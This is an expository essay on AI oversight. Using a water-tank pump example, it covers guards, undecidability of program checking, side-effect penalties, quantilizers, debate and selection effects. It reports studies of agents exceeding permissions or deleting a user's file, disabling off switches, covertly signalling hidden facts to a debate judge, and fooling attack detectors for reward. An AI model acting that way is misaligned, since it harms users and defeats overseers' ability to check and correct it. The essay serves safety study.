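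The designers then have to decide how to reward the program when the shield overrules it. If they don't penalise the unsafe choice, training does little to discourage it, and the resulting schedule may be safe with the shield but disastrous without it. An overseer should therefore endorse the schedule and its shield together, and reassess the schedule if anyone proposes to remove the shield.

Google's data-centre cooling system, described earlier, is an example of a guarded method. It had two layers of protection, the AI system's own choice among safe actions and the local control system's list of limits. Only the first depended on what the AI system had learned. The average energy savings of around 30 percent measure how well the method worked, not how well the safeguards would have handled a dangerous instruction.

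Engineers still use such guards. Kley-Holsteg's 2026 water supply study, for example, also protects the tank with thresholds. Researchers have extended the approach to AI systems that write and run computer programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, mentions protocols in which a trusted AI model audits or rewrites code from an untrusted one before it runs. He notes their guarantees are empirical, not universal. A trusted model can miss something in a program, whereas the tank guard only has to compare a number with 1.5 and 4.5.

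### What no checker can decide

Unlike the tank, whose state is a single number, a program can do almost anything. In a preprint, Pérez-Acle asks whether a gatekeeper can decide from a program's code whether it may run. One of his rules is that the program must never perform a certain operation, which he calls opening the safe.

An overseer can know exactly how a method works and still not know whether it will stay within its limits. For example, a program might go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. People have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one, but nobody has proved the conjecture. So although the program is only a few lines long and anyone can follow every step, no gatekeeper can currently certify that it will never open the safe.

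No gatekeeper can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones, though a better gatekeeper might eventually handle Goldbach's conjecture. Pérez-Acle's proof uses Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always decide this correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, stops if the checker outputs "never stops", and runs forever if it outputs "stops". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

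The same limit applies to safety. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and then opens the safe. This program is safe exactly when the computation never stops. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could therefore identify every computation that never stops. We can already confirm that a computation stops by running it until it does, so the two procedures together would solve the halting problem.

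Pérez-Acle takes this construction from Alfonseca and colleagues. He also builds on several older results. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute, and the Rice–Shapiro theorem concerns which of those questions can be answered yes from finite evidence. Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to refer to its own code, and Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider worked out which policies a checker can enforce.

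Watching a program for long enough will reveal any violation of a prohibition, but it can't confirm that there will never be one. For the rule that every request must eventually get an answer, no procedure can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance.

The same is true of the rule that a program's output must not depend on a secret, which has to be checked by comparing at least two runs. The loan model broke a rule of this kind, against using an applicant's nationality, and a monitor that read one summary at a time therefore missed the bias. To enforce such a rule, an overseer has to compare outputs across pairs of cases.

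A gatekeeper can still be useful because it doesn't need to reach the right verdict on every program. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the set of those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. Pérez-Acle shows that the gatekeeper can do its job if there is a checkable set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The gatekeeper admits only the programs in A, so it rejects some safe programs, but it admits every program it must and no forbidden ones. A simple choice of A is the set of programs with no instruction for opening the safe. With proof-carrying code, A is the set of programs that come with valid proofs. Another of Pérez-Acle's examples is eBPF, a system for adding programs to an operating system's kernel. Its verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe.

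Simple tests can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine of a certain kind with three, four and five states. A test that accepted only machines with no forbidden operation admitted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. If a gatekeeper rejects a method for this reason, the AI system can look for another that is easier to check, though it may perform less well.

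A guard avoids the problem differently, by intervening whenever the method is about to do something unsafe. It doesn't classify the method or predict what it will do. The tank guard would work equally well if the schedule's next instruction depended on Goldbach's conjecture, because it can take over even if the schedule never gives an instruction.

The difficulty also seems to be rare among programs that nobody designed to cause it. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running each for 128 steps or more missed none. These results do not cover programs designed to defeat a checker, and methods that an AI system has selected for high scores may not resemble random programs.

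### Checking a limited future

The halting problem is irrelevant if an overseer only needs to know whether a method will stay within its limits for the next thousand steps. In principle, she can always find out by running the program for that many steps in isolation, with the forbidden operation blocked.

But a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this. Pérez-Acle again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes with enough time to spare, the program can make its verdict wrong. He tried this against eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the program for the full time was always right. The other seven, which took shortcuts such as simulating half the time or searching the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong in every case.

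*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) has a more encouraging result for checks that cover a limited number of steps. A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi first proves, again from the halting problem, that no procedure can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. He then argues that a randomised procedure can efficiently decide whether an agent is safe for its first H steps, if H grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description of the agent and its environment.

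This is consistent with Pérez-Acle's result. Running a program for its full time is practical when the time is short, and Nayebi's condition on H keeps it short. Pérez-Acle's limit matters when the time is enormous compared with the size of the program, which can easily happen because a few lines of code can run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Nayebi's claim has a problem as stated, because he counts an agent as safe only if the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. An agent that tosses 100 coins and misbehaves only if they all come up heads has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of a violation, so it isn't safe by this definition, but no feasible number of trial runs would reveal that. A verifier could discover this trick by reading the code. But the agent could instead treat the coin tosses as a guess at the answer to a hard logical puzzle, and misbehave only if the guess is right. The verifier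 would then have to decide whether the puzzle has any answer. This can be as hard as the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method, randomised or not. So the result seems reliable only for agents whose probability of a violation is either zero or large enough to show up in trials.

Trials can still support a weaker conclusion. The reasoning is the same as for the pump schedule's 30 trial days. After 3,000 independent runs without a violation, an overseer can be fairly confident that the chance of a violation is below 1 in 1,000 per run, at least in the environment where the trials took place.

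A check of the next 24 hours also does not cover the 25th. A pump schedule might keep the tank within its limits all day but leave it at 1.1 metres, with the pumps about to stop. To prevent this, the engineers can require each period to end in a state from which the guard can keep the tank safe. The proof about the tank covers only one hour at a time, but it applies to every later hour because each hour ends with the level between 1 and 5 metres.

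### When the model is wrong

Like the earlier calculation, the tank proof depends on its premises, which now include an accurate gauge and pumps that respond correctly to the guard. If any premise is false, the level may go outside its limits even though the proof has no mistakes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha make this point about the Simplex architecture. The architecture tolerates faulty software, but a physical fault can change how the whole system behaves, and the original design may not work for the changed system.

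Suppose the gauge sticks at 3 metres while the hostile schedule keeps the pumps off. The guard keeps receiving a safe reading, so it never intervenes. If the water started at 3 metres, it would fall to the 1-metre limit in four hours at peak demand and keep falling.

Engineers can allow for some faults by widening the margins. If the pumps might take up to an hour to start after the guard's order, the engineers can raise the lower threshold from 1.5 metres to 2 metres. A level just over 2 metres at one check could then fall to about 1.5 metres by the next, when the guard orders the pumps on. It could fall to about 1 metre before any water arrives.

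Engineers can also monitor whether the assumptions hold. If the level falls while the pumps are on, something is wrong, such as a burst main, a broken pump or a faulty gauge. If the pumps keep to one setting for a whole hour, the level has to change by at least 0.125 metres, so an unchanged reading means the gauge is stuck. The guard can raise an alarm in either case without identifying the cause. Wang and colleagues add an uncertainty monitor to the Simplex architecture, along with controllers designed to tolerate faults. But these tests would miss some faults, such as a gauge that always read half a metre too high. Its readings would change normally, and the guard would let the level fall to 0.5 metres.

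The other techniques also depend on models. Necula's proofs are about an idealised description of a processor, and Nayebi's verifier needs a description of the agent's environment. Engineers can describe a tank accurately with a few numbers, but nobody has a comparably reliable model of the people and computers an AI agent might deal with over the internet. A proof about such an agent would show only that it stays within its limits in the modelled world, and the agent's method might work by exploiting something the model leaves out.

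Even with a perfect model, the proof about the tank covers only the water's depth, so the water could still go stale from standing.

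## Bounding side effects that nobody listed

The tank's water could make people ill even if its level always stays within the limits. Suppose water enters and leaves through a single pipe at the bottom, so that the newest water leaves first and older water stays above it. Under the old schedule, the operators let the level fall to about 1 metre every Sunday and then refilled the tank in one go, which stirred and renewed the water. Under the AI's schedule, the pumps add small amounts at a time and keep the level between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. The oldest 720 cubic metres, equal to 1.5 metres of depth, hardly ever leave, and after some weeks they have lost their disinfectant. Then the level falls to 1.2 metres on a hot day, and the stale water starts to reach the town.

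The gauge readings never left the permitted range. The engineers had no rule requiring the Sunday refill, because the operators did it out of habit and nobody knew that it kept the water fresh. The engineers can now require a full refill every seven days and check that the schedule complies. But they can only write such a rule once somebody has thought of the danger. With thalidomide, a sedative that injured unborn children, people recognized the danger only after children had been injured.

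### Agents that do the job and something else

Language-model agents, which can run commands and use other software, sometimes complete a task but damage something else in the process. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to write a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script again must not append the same text twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the file whose text had been appended, so that there was nothing left to append. The user got the merged file but lost one of the originals.

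On 150 tasks of this kind, the leading agents succeeded 95.1 percent of the time on average, but only 37.0 percent of the time without causing the harm being tested for. These rates aren't typical, because Chen and colleagues built the tasks by rewording ordinary ones until an agent both succeeded and did damage, and then kept the 150 that scored best for quality. They used weaker models to do this, though, and the tasks still led stronger agents to do damage.

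Instead of listing forbidden changes, an overseer can list the permitted ones. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. If W is the set of changes an agent made and A is the set it had permission to make, the violations are

W \ A,

meaning everything in W that isn't in A. Eleven language models attempted every task. In 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made a change outside A. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. The agent should have asked which one the user meant, so any change at all counted as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1 percent. Success rates were a poor guide to which models would overstep. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each achieved the goal in about 88 percent of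 runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 percent of its runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent.

A list of permissions works well in an office system, where software can record every change an agent makes. It would not have helped the waterworks, because the AI's schedule only switches the pumps on and off, which the AI is allowed to do, and the water goes stale as a result. Even in an office, a permission list doesn't measure harm, since an agent could ruin a business deal with an email it was allowed to send.

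### Compared with what?

To limit the consequences of a method, an overseer needs to measure them. A side effect is *bounded* if she can show that

d(s; s′) ≤ B.

Here s is the state of the world after the method has run for some time, s′ is the *baseline*, the state the world would otherwise have been in, d measures the difference between them, and B is a limit she sets in advance. Choosing the baseline is harder than it sounds, because a system that has to keep d small will act to make the world resemble it.

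*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with agents in small simulated grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. With the simplest baseline, the state in which the agent started, the agent tries to keep everything as it was, so it has a reason to take the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it.

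Another option is the *inaction* baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the agent's job is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt, an intact vase counts as a side effect, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

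In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. The agent also has to predict both outcomes far enough ahead to catch delayed effects, since a vase that it places on the moving belt is still intact a second later and breaks only later.

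But doing nothing isn't always harmless. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. An agent driving the car could therefore spill coffee without penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. At the waterworks, doing nothing might mean leaving the pumps off, which would empty the tank within two days. The engineers would do better to use the old schedule as their baseline. They still have to decide when the comparison starts.

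| Baseline for the tank | Does the stale water count as a side effect? |
|---|---|
| The tank on the day the AI took over | Yes, but so does any change in the level caused by the weather |
| Pumps off since that day | Yes, but so does having any water in the tank at all |
| The old schedule since that day | Yes, because the operators would have refilled the tank every Sunday |
| The old schedule from this hour onwards | Hardly at all |

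The fresh hourly comparison in the last row misses the problem because it measures the effect of only one more hour of the AI's schedule. On a Wednesday, both futures include a refill on the coming Sunday, so that hour makes almost no difference to the age of the water. On Sunday, it delays the refill by only an hour. The same is true an hour later, and so the refill never happens. The engineers could catch this by comparing with the old schedule since the day the AI took over, but that would bring back the incentive to undo good changes. With any baseline taken from usual practice, the old schedule's faults also count as normal.

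### Keeping other states within reach

An overseer who has settled on a baseline still needs the measure d. If d measures only how hard it would be to return to the baseline, an agent that breaks one vase incurs the maximum penalty, because it can never return, and it can then break ninety-nine more with no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which penalizes the agent for all the states it has made harder to reach.

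Suppose an agent needs N steps to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where E is the average over chance events and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could act. The number γ is at most 1, and a lower γ makes slow routes count for less. With γ = 1, R is just the agent's best chance of ever getting to y. If S is the set of all states and |S| is how many there are, the side effect is

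d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

which is the average loss of reachability over every state x in S.

Three vases, each either intact or broken, have eight possible states. If all three are intact and γ = 1, the agent can reach all eight. Breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, so d is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, so d is 7/8. The measure rises with the damage, but far from proportionally. With 100 vases, breaking the first still gives 0.5, and breaking all of them gives just under 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value more, which might correct this.

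The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus β times d, where the designers choose β. This allows some damage when the task requires it. An agent that has to make an omelette should break eggs, which a strict rule against anything irreversible would forbid. But an agent crossing a room should walk around a vase if the detour is short.

With γ = 1, relative reachability would probably miss the stale water. The operators can flush the tank at any time, so every state of the tank remains reachable. The harm becomes irreversible only when somebody drinks the water and falls ill, and the measure can register this only if the engineers' model includes the townspeople.

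### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner and colleagues' method, *attainable utility preservation*, is based on the observation that designers often give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed something the right goal requires. But an agent that can still pursue many other goals can probably still pursue the right one, even if nobody knows yet what that is.

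The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue but has to remain able to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then devoted itself to that goal. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises the adjusted reward

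R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

A higher λ makes the agent more cautious. SCALE accounts for the arbitrary size of the Q values, and can be the sum of the Q values for doing nothing.

Suppose electricity is unusually cheap tonight. The AI system can wait and let the old schedule run, top up the tank a little (action A), or fill it almost to the limit (action B). One auxiliary goal is to replace all the water in the tank by morning, and the other is to have plenty of water for fighting a fire. If the system waits, it could still score 10 on the first goal and 4 on the second. The attainable scores are 9 and 4 after action A, and 2 and 9 after action B. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example sets λ to 0.5 and leaves out SCALE.

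| Action | Reward | Total change in the auxiliary goals | 0.5 × change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 8 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The system chooses A, although B has the higher reward. Dividing by SCALE, which is 10 + 4 = 14 here, would make it choose B, because A would score about 4.96 and B about 7.54. The designers would then have to raise λ above 3.5 for the system to choose A. An overseer therefore learns little from a penalty until she knows how heavily it is weighted.

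She can use the weight λ to bound the penalty. Waiting has no penalty. If the system always picks the action with the highest score, its choice scores at least as well as waiting, so λ times the penalty can't be more than the extra reward. Suppose no action can earn over 8 more than waiting. With λ at 0.5 and no SCALE, the penalty for the chosen action is at most 8/0.5 = 16. She doesn't need to know why the action earns so much. But the bound covers only a single decision and limits only the change in these two goals.

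The system's choice depends on which goals the designers include. If they had forgotten the goal of replacing the water, A would score 5 and B would score 8 − 2.5 = 5.5. The system would then choose B, the action that makes the water hardest to replace.

More than a third of B's penalty comes from an improvement, the extra water for fighting fires. Turner and colleagues penalise improvements deliberately. If an agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch improves its ability to achieve almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising improvements also makes the agent less willing to make changes that people would welcome.

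Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, bumped into a person, and disabled its off switch. An agent with the full penalty avoided all three, and it didn't put a rescued vase back on the belt or block a pallet on its way to a person. An earlier version of relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses, failed the vase and off-switch tests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used their baseline and also penalised gains.

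They generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough. This is the best evidence that a penalty can prevent side effects that nobody listed, but it comes from worlds with only a few squares, where a stuck crate or a disabled switch affects most goals. At the waterworks, random goals about pumps and water levels would never involve disinfectant unless somebody had included it in the model. Relative reachability is also hard to compute in larger worlds, because the exact calculation needs the reachability of every state from every other. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this is feasible only in very simple worlds.

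### Penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty for language-model agents by replacing the Q values with scores from several automated overseers. These can be smaller language models, each looking for one kind of problem. If qᵢ(s, a) is the score that overseer i gives to action a, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

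Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own utility minus λΔ. There is no SCALE, because the procedure adjusts λ after every action:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the harm the last action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm people will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α and η are both 0.1, an action with the maximum harm raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level when one action in ten is this harmful, and rises when harm is more frequent. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm settles at α or below, whatever situations the agent meets. They assume that the baseline action is always harmless, and that every other action differs from it in at least one overseer's score.

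They tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can lie, steal and betray people to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. In one game, the unrestricted agent's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5 percent. With a target of 15 percent, the rate was 12.7 percent and the agent earned about as much reward as before. With a target of 5 percent, the rate was 6.2 percent and the reward fell by about a quarter. Rates also stayed close to their targets in an experiment with software repairs.

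The guarantee applies only to harms that somebody can recognise and score. If nobody tests the water, ℓ stays at zero, and the procedure gradually reduces λ while the disinfectant disappears. Overman and Bayati also say their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average.

### Choosing from what people already do

The engineers can limit harm they can't recognise by keeping the AI's choices close to those of experienced operators. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise way to do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system that is tasked with making money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it accidentally causes a crash. Such a system picks whichever action scores best. Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, picks at random from the actions that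 score fairly well.

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution p, which gives the probability of each action. For the waterworks, p(a) could be the probability that an experienced operator would draw up schedule a. The quantilizer ranks the schedules by cost and keeps the cheapest ones, stopping when their probabilities under p add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to p.

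The probabilities of the schedules it keeps used to add up to q and must now add up to 1, so each one rises from p(a) to p(a)/q. The probability of every other schedule falls to zero. So the quantilizer never picks a schedule with probability greater than p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any harm that schedule a might do, as long as it is never negative. Then

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ Σₐ (p(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · (expected harm from the operators).

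Suppose the operators have drawn up 1,000 schedules over the years, all equally likely under p, and one of them left out the Sunday refill. If we count the harm as 1 for that schedule and 0 for the others, the expected harm under p is 0.001. With q = 0.05, the quantilizer picks at random from the cheapest 50. In the worst case, the harmful schedule is one of these, and the quantilizer picks it with probability 1/50 = 0.02, which equals 0.001/0.05. A system that always took the cheapest schedule would pick the harmful one every time if it were the cheapest.

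The procedure never uses c, so the bound also holds for harms that nobody could write down. An engineer who has never heard of disinfectant gets the same protection as one who has, and neither needs to know why the chosen schedule does little harm.

However, the bound depends on the operators' expected harm being low in the situation where the quantilizer will act. If they have never run the tank through a heatwave, their record may be weak evidence about the next one. An action must also do the same harm whoever chooses it. A share sale that is harmless when one trader makes it could cause a crash if ten thousand copies of an AI system make it at once. And the engineers have to count harms separately from benefits. If half the operators' schedules did 10 units of harm and the other half did 10 units of good, the average would be zero, but the cheapest schedules might all be harmful.

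Repeated use weakens the protection. If the quantilizer picks a new schedule every week for 50 weeks, the expected number of weeks without a refill could be as high as 50 × 0.02 = 1, compared with 0.05 for the operators. Suppose people fall ill only when the tank goes two weeks in a row without a refill. If the operators choose each week's schedule independently, the probability of missing both refills in any given pair of weeks is one in a million. For the quantilizer, it could be 0.02², or 400 in a million, so the factor of 20 becomes a factor of 400. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions, but it assumes cost independence.

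The method also rules out most discoveries. Google estimated that a human would choose AlphaGo's Move 37 with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer based on human play with q = 0.05 would therefore choose it with a probability of at most 0.0001/0.05, or 0.2 percent. To play it half the time, the quantilizer would need a q of 1/5,000 or less, and the bound would then allow at least 5,000 times the expected harm of human play. If the operators use the same schedule every week, the best 5 percent of their choices is that same schedule, so the quantilizer saves nothing.

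### Effects on the overseer's judgment

What the AI system tells the engineers can also have side effects, because they will use it in later decisions. Even a correct answer can influence them in ways unrelated to their question.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines this problem in debate, a proposed form of oversight in which capable AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. A debater may have several sound arguments for the right verdict and can choose among them for its own reasons. In the paper's example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that also suggests someone neglected the maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict and also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody had asked her to consider.

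Holland and colleagues analyse a formal version of debate with up to T rounds. In each round, the debater reports a probability, and an opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. A debater that wants to convey a hidden fact can shift all its reports up by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and down by Δ if it is false. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes, but the information the judge receives about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a ceiling.

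These numbers give no reason to think such signals would matter in a debate short enough for a person to read. In this model d is at least 150, so Δ has to be below 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly 6 million rounds. The result is also about information in the record, which a judge might not notice or be persuaded by. Choosing which evidence to present, as in the bridge example, would probably influence a human judge much faster, but the theorems don't measure that.

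Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, in which the opponent averages the debater's errors over the last W rounds. Honest errors mostly cancel out but a steady push in one direction doesn't, so the opponent can detect a push about √W times smaller, or a hundred times smaller when W = 10,000. This gives the judge more work, and it only catches debaters that keep pushing the same way.

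The waterworks could run into the same problem without any debate. Suppose the engineers ask the AI system for ten weeks of records to check that the water level stayed within its limits. The system supplies genuine records, but all ten weeks happen to show unusually large savings. The engineers correctly conclude that the level stayed within its limits, but they also overestimate the savings and may be readier to let the system run other towns' tanks. Penalising the system for changing their beliefs would be a poor solution, since they asked for the records to learn something. It would be simpler for them to pick the ten weeks themselves, at random.

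## Whether unexplained success weakens a safety check

The AI system considered a huge number of pump schedules and proposed this one to the engineers because it scored well. If schedules that do some hidden damage tend to score well, the proposed schedule is more likely than an ordinary one to do hidden damage. Similarly, ten weeks of records picked for their large savings would mislead the engineers even if every figure were genuine.

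The argument has four premises:

1. The AI system selected the method because it scored well.
2. The overseer doesn't know why it scored well.
3. A method can score well by a route that her check doesn't cover. It may break a limit that nobody wrote down, or falsify an assumption on which the check relies.
4. Methods that take such a route reach a high score more often than methods that don't.

If all four are true, passing the check gives her less evidence about this method than it would about one whose designers knew why it works. The last premise is needed because selecting for high scores wouldn't favour methods that break a limit if breaking it brought no advantage. This premise is often true of limits that matter, since people seldom forbid things that nobody would gain by doing.

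### What selection does to the odds

Suppose that starting two pumps together sends a pressure surge through the pipes, which can crack an old water main. The engineers have set no limit on surges, and their water-level calculation doesn't include them. Suppose also that the electricity meter reads too low whenever two pumps start together, so schedules that often do this seem cheap.

The AI system generates 10,000 schedules. The guard on the tank ensures that they all keep the water between 1 and 5 metres, but 2 percent of them, or 200, cause dangerous surges. Half of those 200 reach the top score because of the meter. Of the other 9,800, only 1 percent, or 98, reach the top score, and those really do save money. So 100 of the 198 top scorers, or about 51 percent, cause surges. An engineer who assumed that a top-scoring schedule had only the overall 2 percent chance of causing a surge would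 underestimate the risk by a factor of about 25.

In general, suppose a share b of the candidates breach a limit that the check doesn't cover. If a share s of those and a share t of the rest reach the top score, then

P(breach | top score) = bs / (bs + (1 − b)t).

The result depends only on b and on the ratio s/t, which measures how much a breach helps.

| How much a breach helps (s/t) | Risk if 2% of candidates breach | Risk if 0.1% of candidates breach |
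|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 17% | 1% |
| 50 | 51% | 4.8% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true values of b, s and t for a real AI system. The risk could be negligible or about 50%, and the overseer can't find out which by repeating a check that doesn't cover the breach.

Finding out why the schedule succeeds could help her judge the risk. If she shows that the pumps lift the water less far and that this accounts for the whole saving, the top score stops being evidence of surges, and the risk falls back towards 2 percent. Some risk remains because a schedule could lift the water less far and also start two pumps together. She would still have to check the pipes to rule that out.

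The risk also grows with the size of the search. Assume that all the schedules below the top score do about equally well. An engineer who draws up one schedule at random has a 2 percent chance of causing surges. If she tries five and keeps the best, the chance is about 6 percent. If an AI system tries 200 and keeps the best, it's about 50 percent. In this example the risk levels off at 51 percent, because surge-free schedules can reach the top score too. If the best surge-causing schedules outscored every surge-free one, a large enough search would almost always return one that causes surges.

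### Circuits that used the laboratory

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a search that found routes of this kind in real hardware. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25,000-cycle-per-second oscillator, a circuit whose output swings steadily back and forth. The search could connect ten transistors in almost any way through a board of programmable switches, but it couldn't use capacitors, which normally set the timing in such circuits.

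At first Layzell rewarded only oscillation, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to improve on. He therefore gave some reward for any strong output, even noise. Each test took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds. Ten of his 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency.

The researchers used an oscilloscope to examine the circuits and found that some had scored well without oscillating stably. These circuits had apparently picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and the signals stayed steady long enough to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial.

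Suppose an overseer had required that the circuit receive no outside signals, and had checked by reading the wiring diagram. The radio would have passed, because nobody thought of the board's tracks as a component. She would have had a much better chance of catching it if she had asked why the circuit scored well.

The same laboratory produced other examples. Some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because it gave current a path to ground. Some oscillators ran well until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell point out that people who build a simulation include only what they think is relevant, so no simulation would have included these effects. The models people use for safety checks also leave out whatever their builders think is irrelevant.

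These cases are good evidence that selection finds solutions outside the designers' model, but weaker evidence about harm. Nobody was in danger, the score explicitly rewarded noise, and Bird and Layzell don't report how many circuits were radios. Their search, like Thompson's, also ran on physical equipment. A search run entirely in simulation could not have found the radio waves, though it might have found mistakes in the simulation.

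### Christiano and Dai on refusing what nobody understands

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai argued about what an overseer should do with actions she can't explain. Christiano proposed training AI systems under a series of overseers, each stronger than the last because she can use the help of earlier AI systems. Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale she didn't understand. This would limit the agent to her level at first, but later overseers would understand more.

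Christiano replied that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that people probably depend on many such regularities when they act intelligently. An overseer who rejects these actions gives up their benefits. A stronger overseer may eventually see why one of them works, but by then the agent will have found others that are even harder to explain. Rejecting unexplained actions will therefore always mean losing some benefits, and developers who allow them will have more capable systems.

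Dai also suggested that the agent could explain itself. Christiano doubted this would be enough, because the overseer may need hints about why an action is *bad*, and rewarding the agent for convincing her doesn't obviously encourage it to give such hints. The agent may also have absorbed complicated patterns from its training data that no hint could convey.

Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't approve an action just because it was seen to work. Christiano answered that accepting "well it worked, didn't it?" brings back the original danger, since the agent may know why the result was worse than it looked. In his example, someone wants an AI system to protect her from attack, and rewards it whenever it looks as if no attack has happened. The system searches for actions that will lead her to conclude that she wasn't attacked, such as disabling whatever would have detected an attack. This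 is an extreme case of the selection argument, because the harmful action is what earns the reward.

Dai suggested a different test, in which the overseer asks herself how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it. She would sometimes approve an action with bad effects she hadn't foreseen, but she would make the same mistake with her own ideas. Christiano disagreed. He said that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or ran a really powerful search, and that he finds powerful searches by people scary for the same reason.

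He conceded that an overseer sometimes expects an action to go well only because similar actions have gone well before, and that such reasoning is too important to leave out. Dai replied that people must then face the same risk in their own decisions. In his example, Dai has an imperfect detector of network attacks and tries several ways of protecting his network. If one of them happened to make the detector report "no attack" during an attack, he would conclude that it works and use it more.

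Dai is right that there is no sharp line between the overseer's own decisions and the agent's, but the risks can still differ enormously. Someone who tries five protections will probably not stumble on one that fools the detector, whereas a search through millions may well find one, as with the 200 pump schedules. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues propose changing what training rewards so that it stops favouring such discoveries.

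Christiano also raised a problem with accepting only actions that people understand. Every action has many consequences that we understand and many that we don't, so the rule doesn't tell us which actions to accept. An overseer can make the rule usable by specifying which consequences she has to understand, such as how high the water will rise, but she will then miss the surges unless she thought to include pressure.

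### A blueprint for an air conditioner

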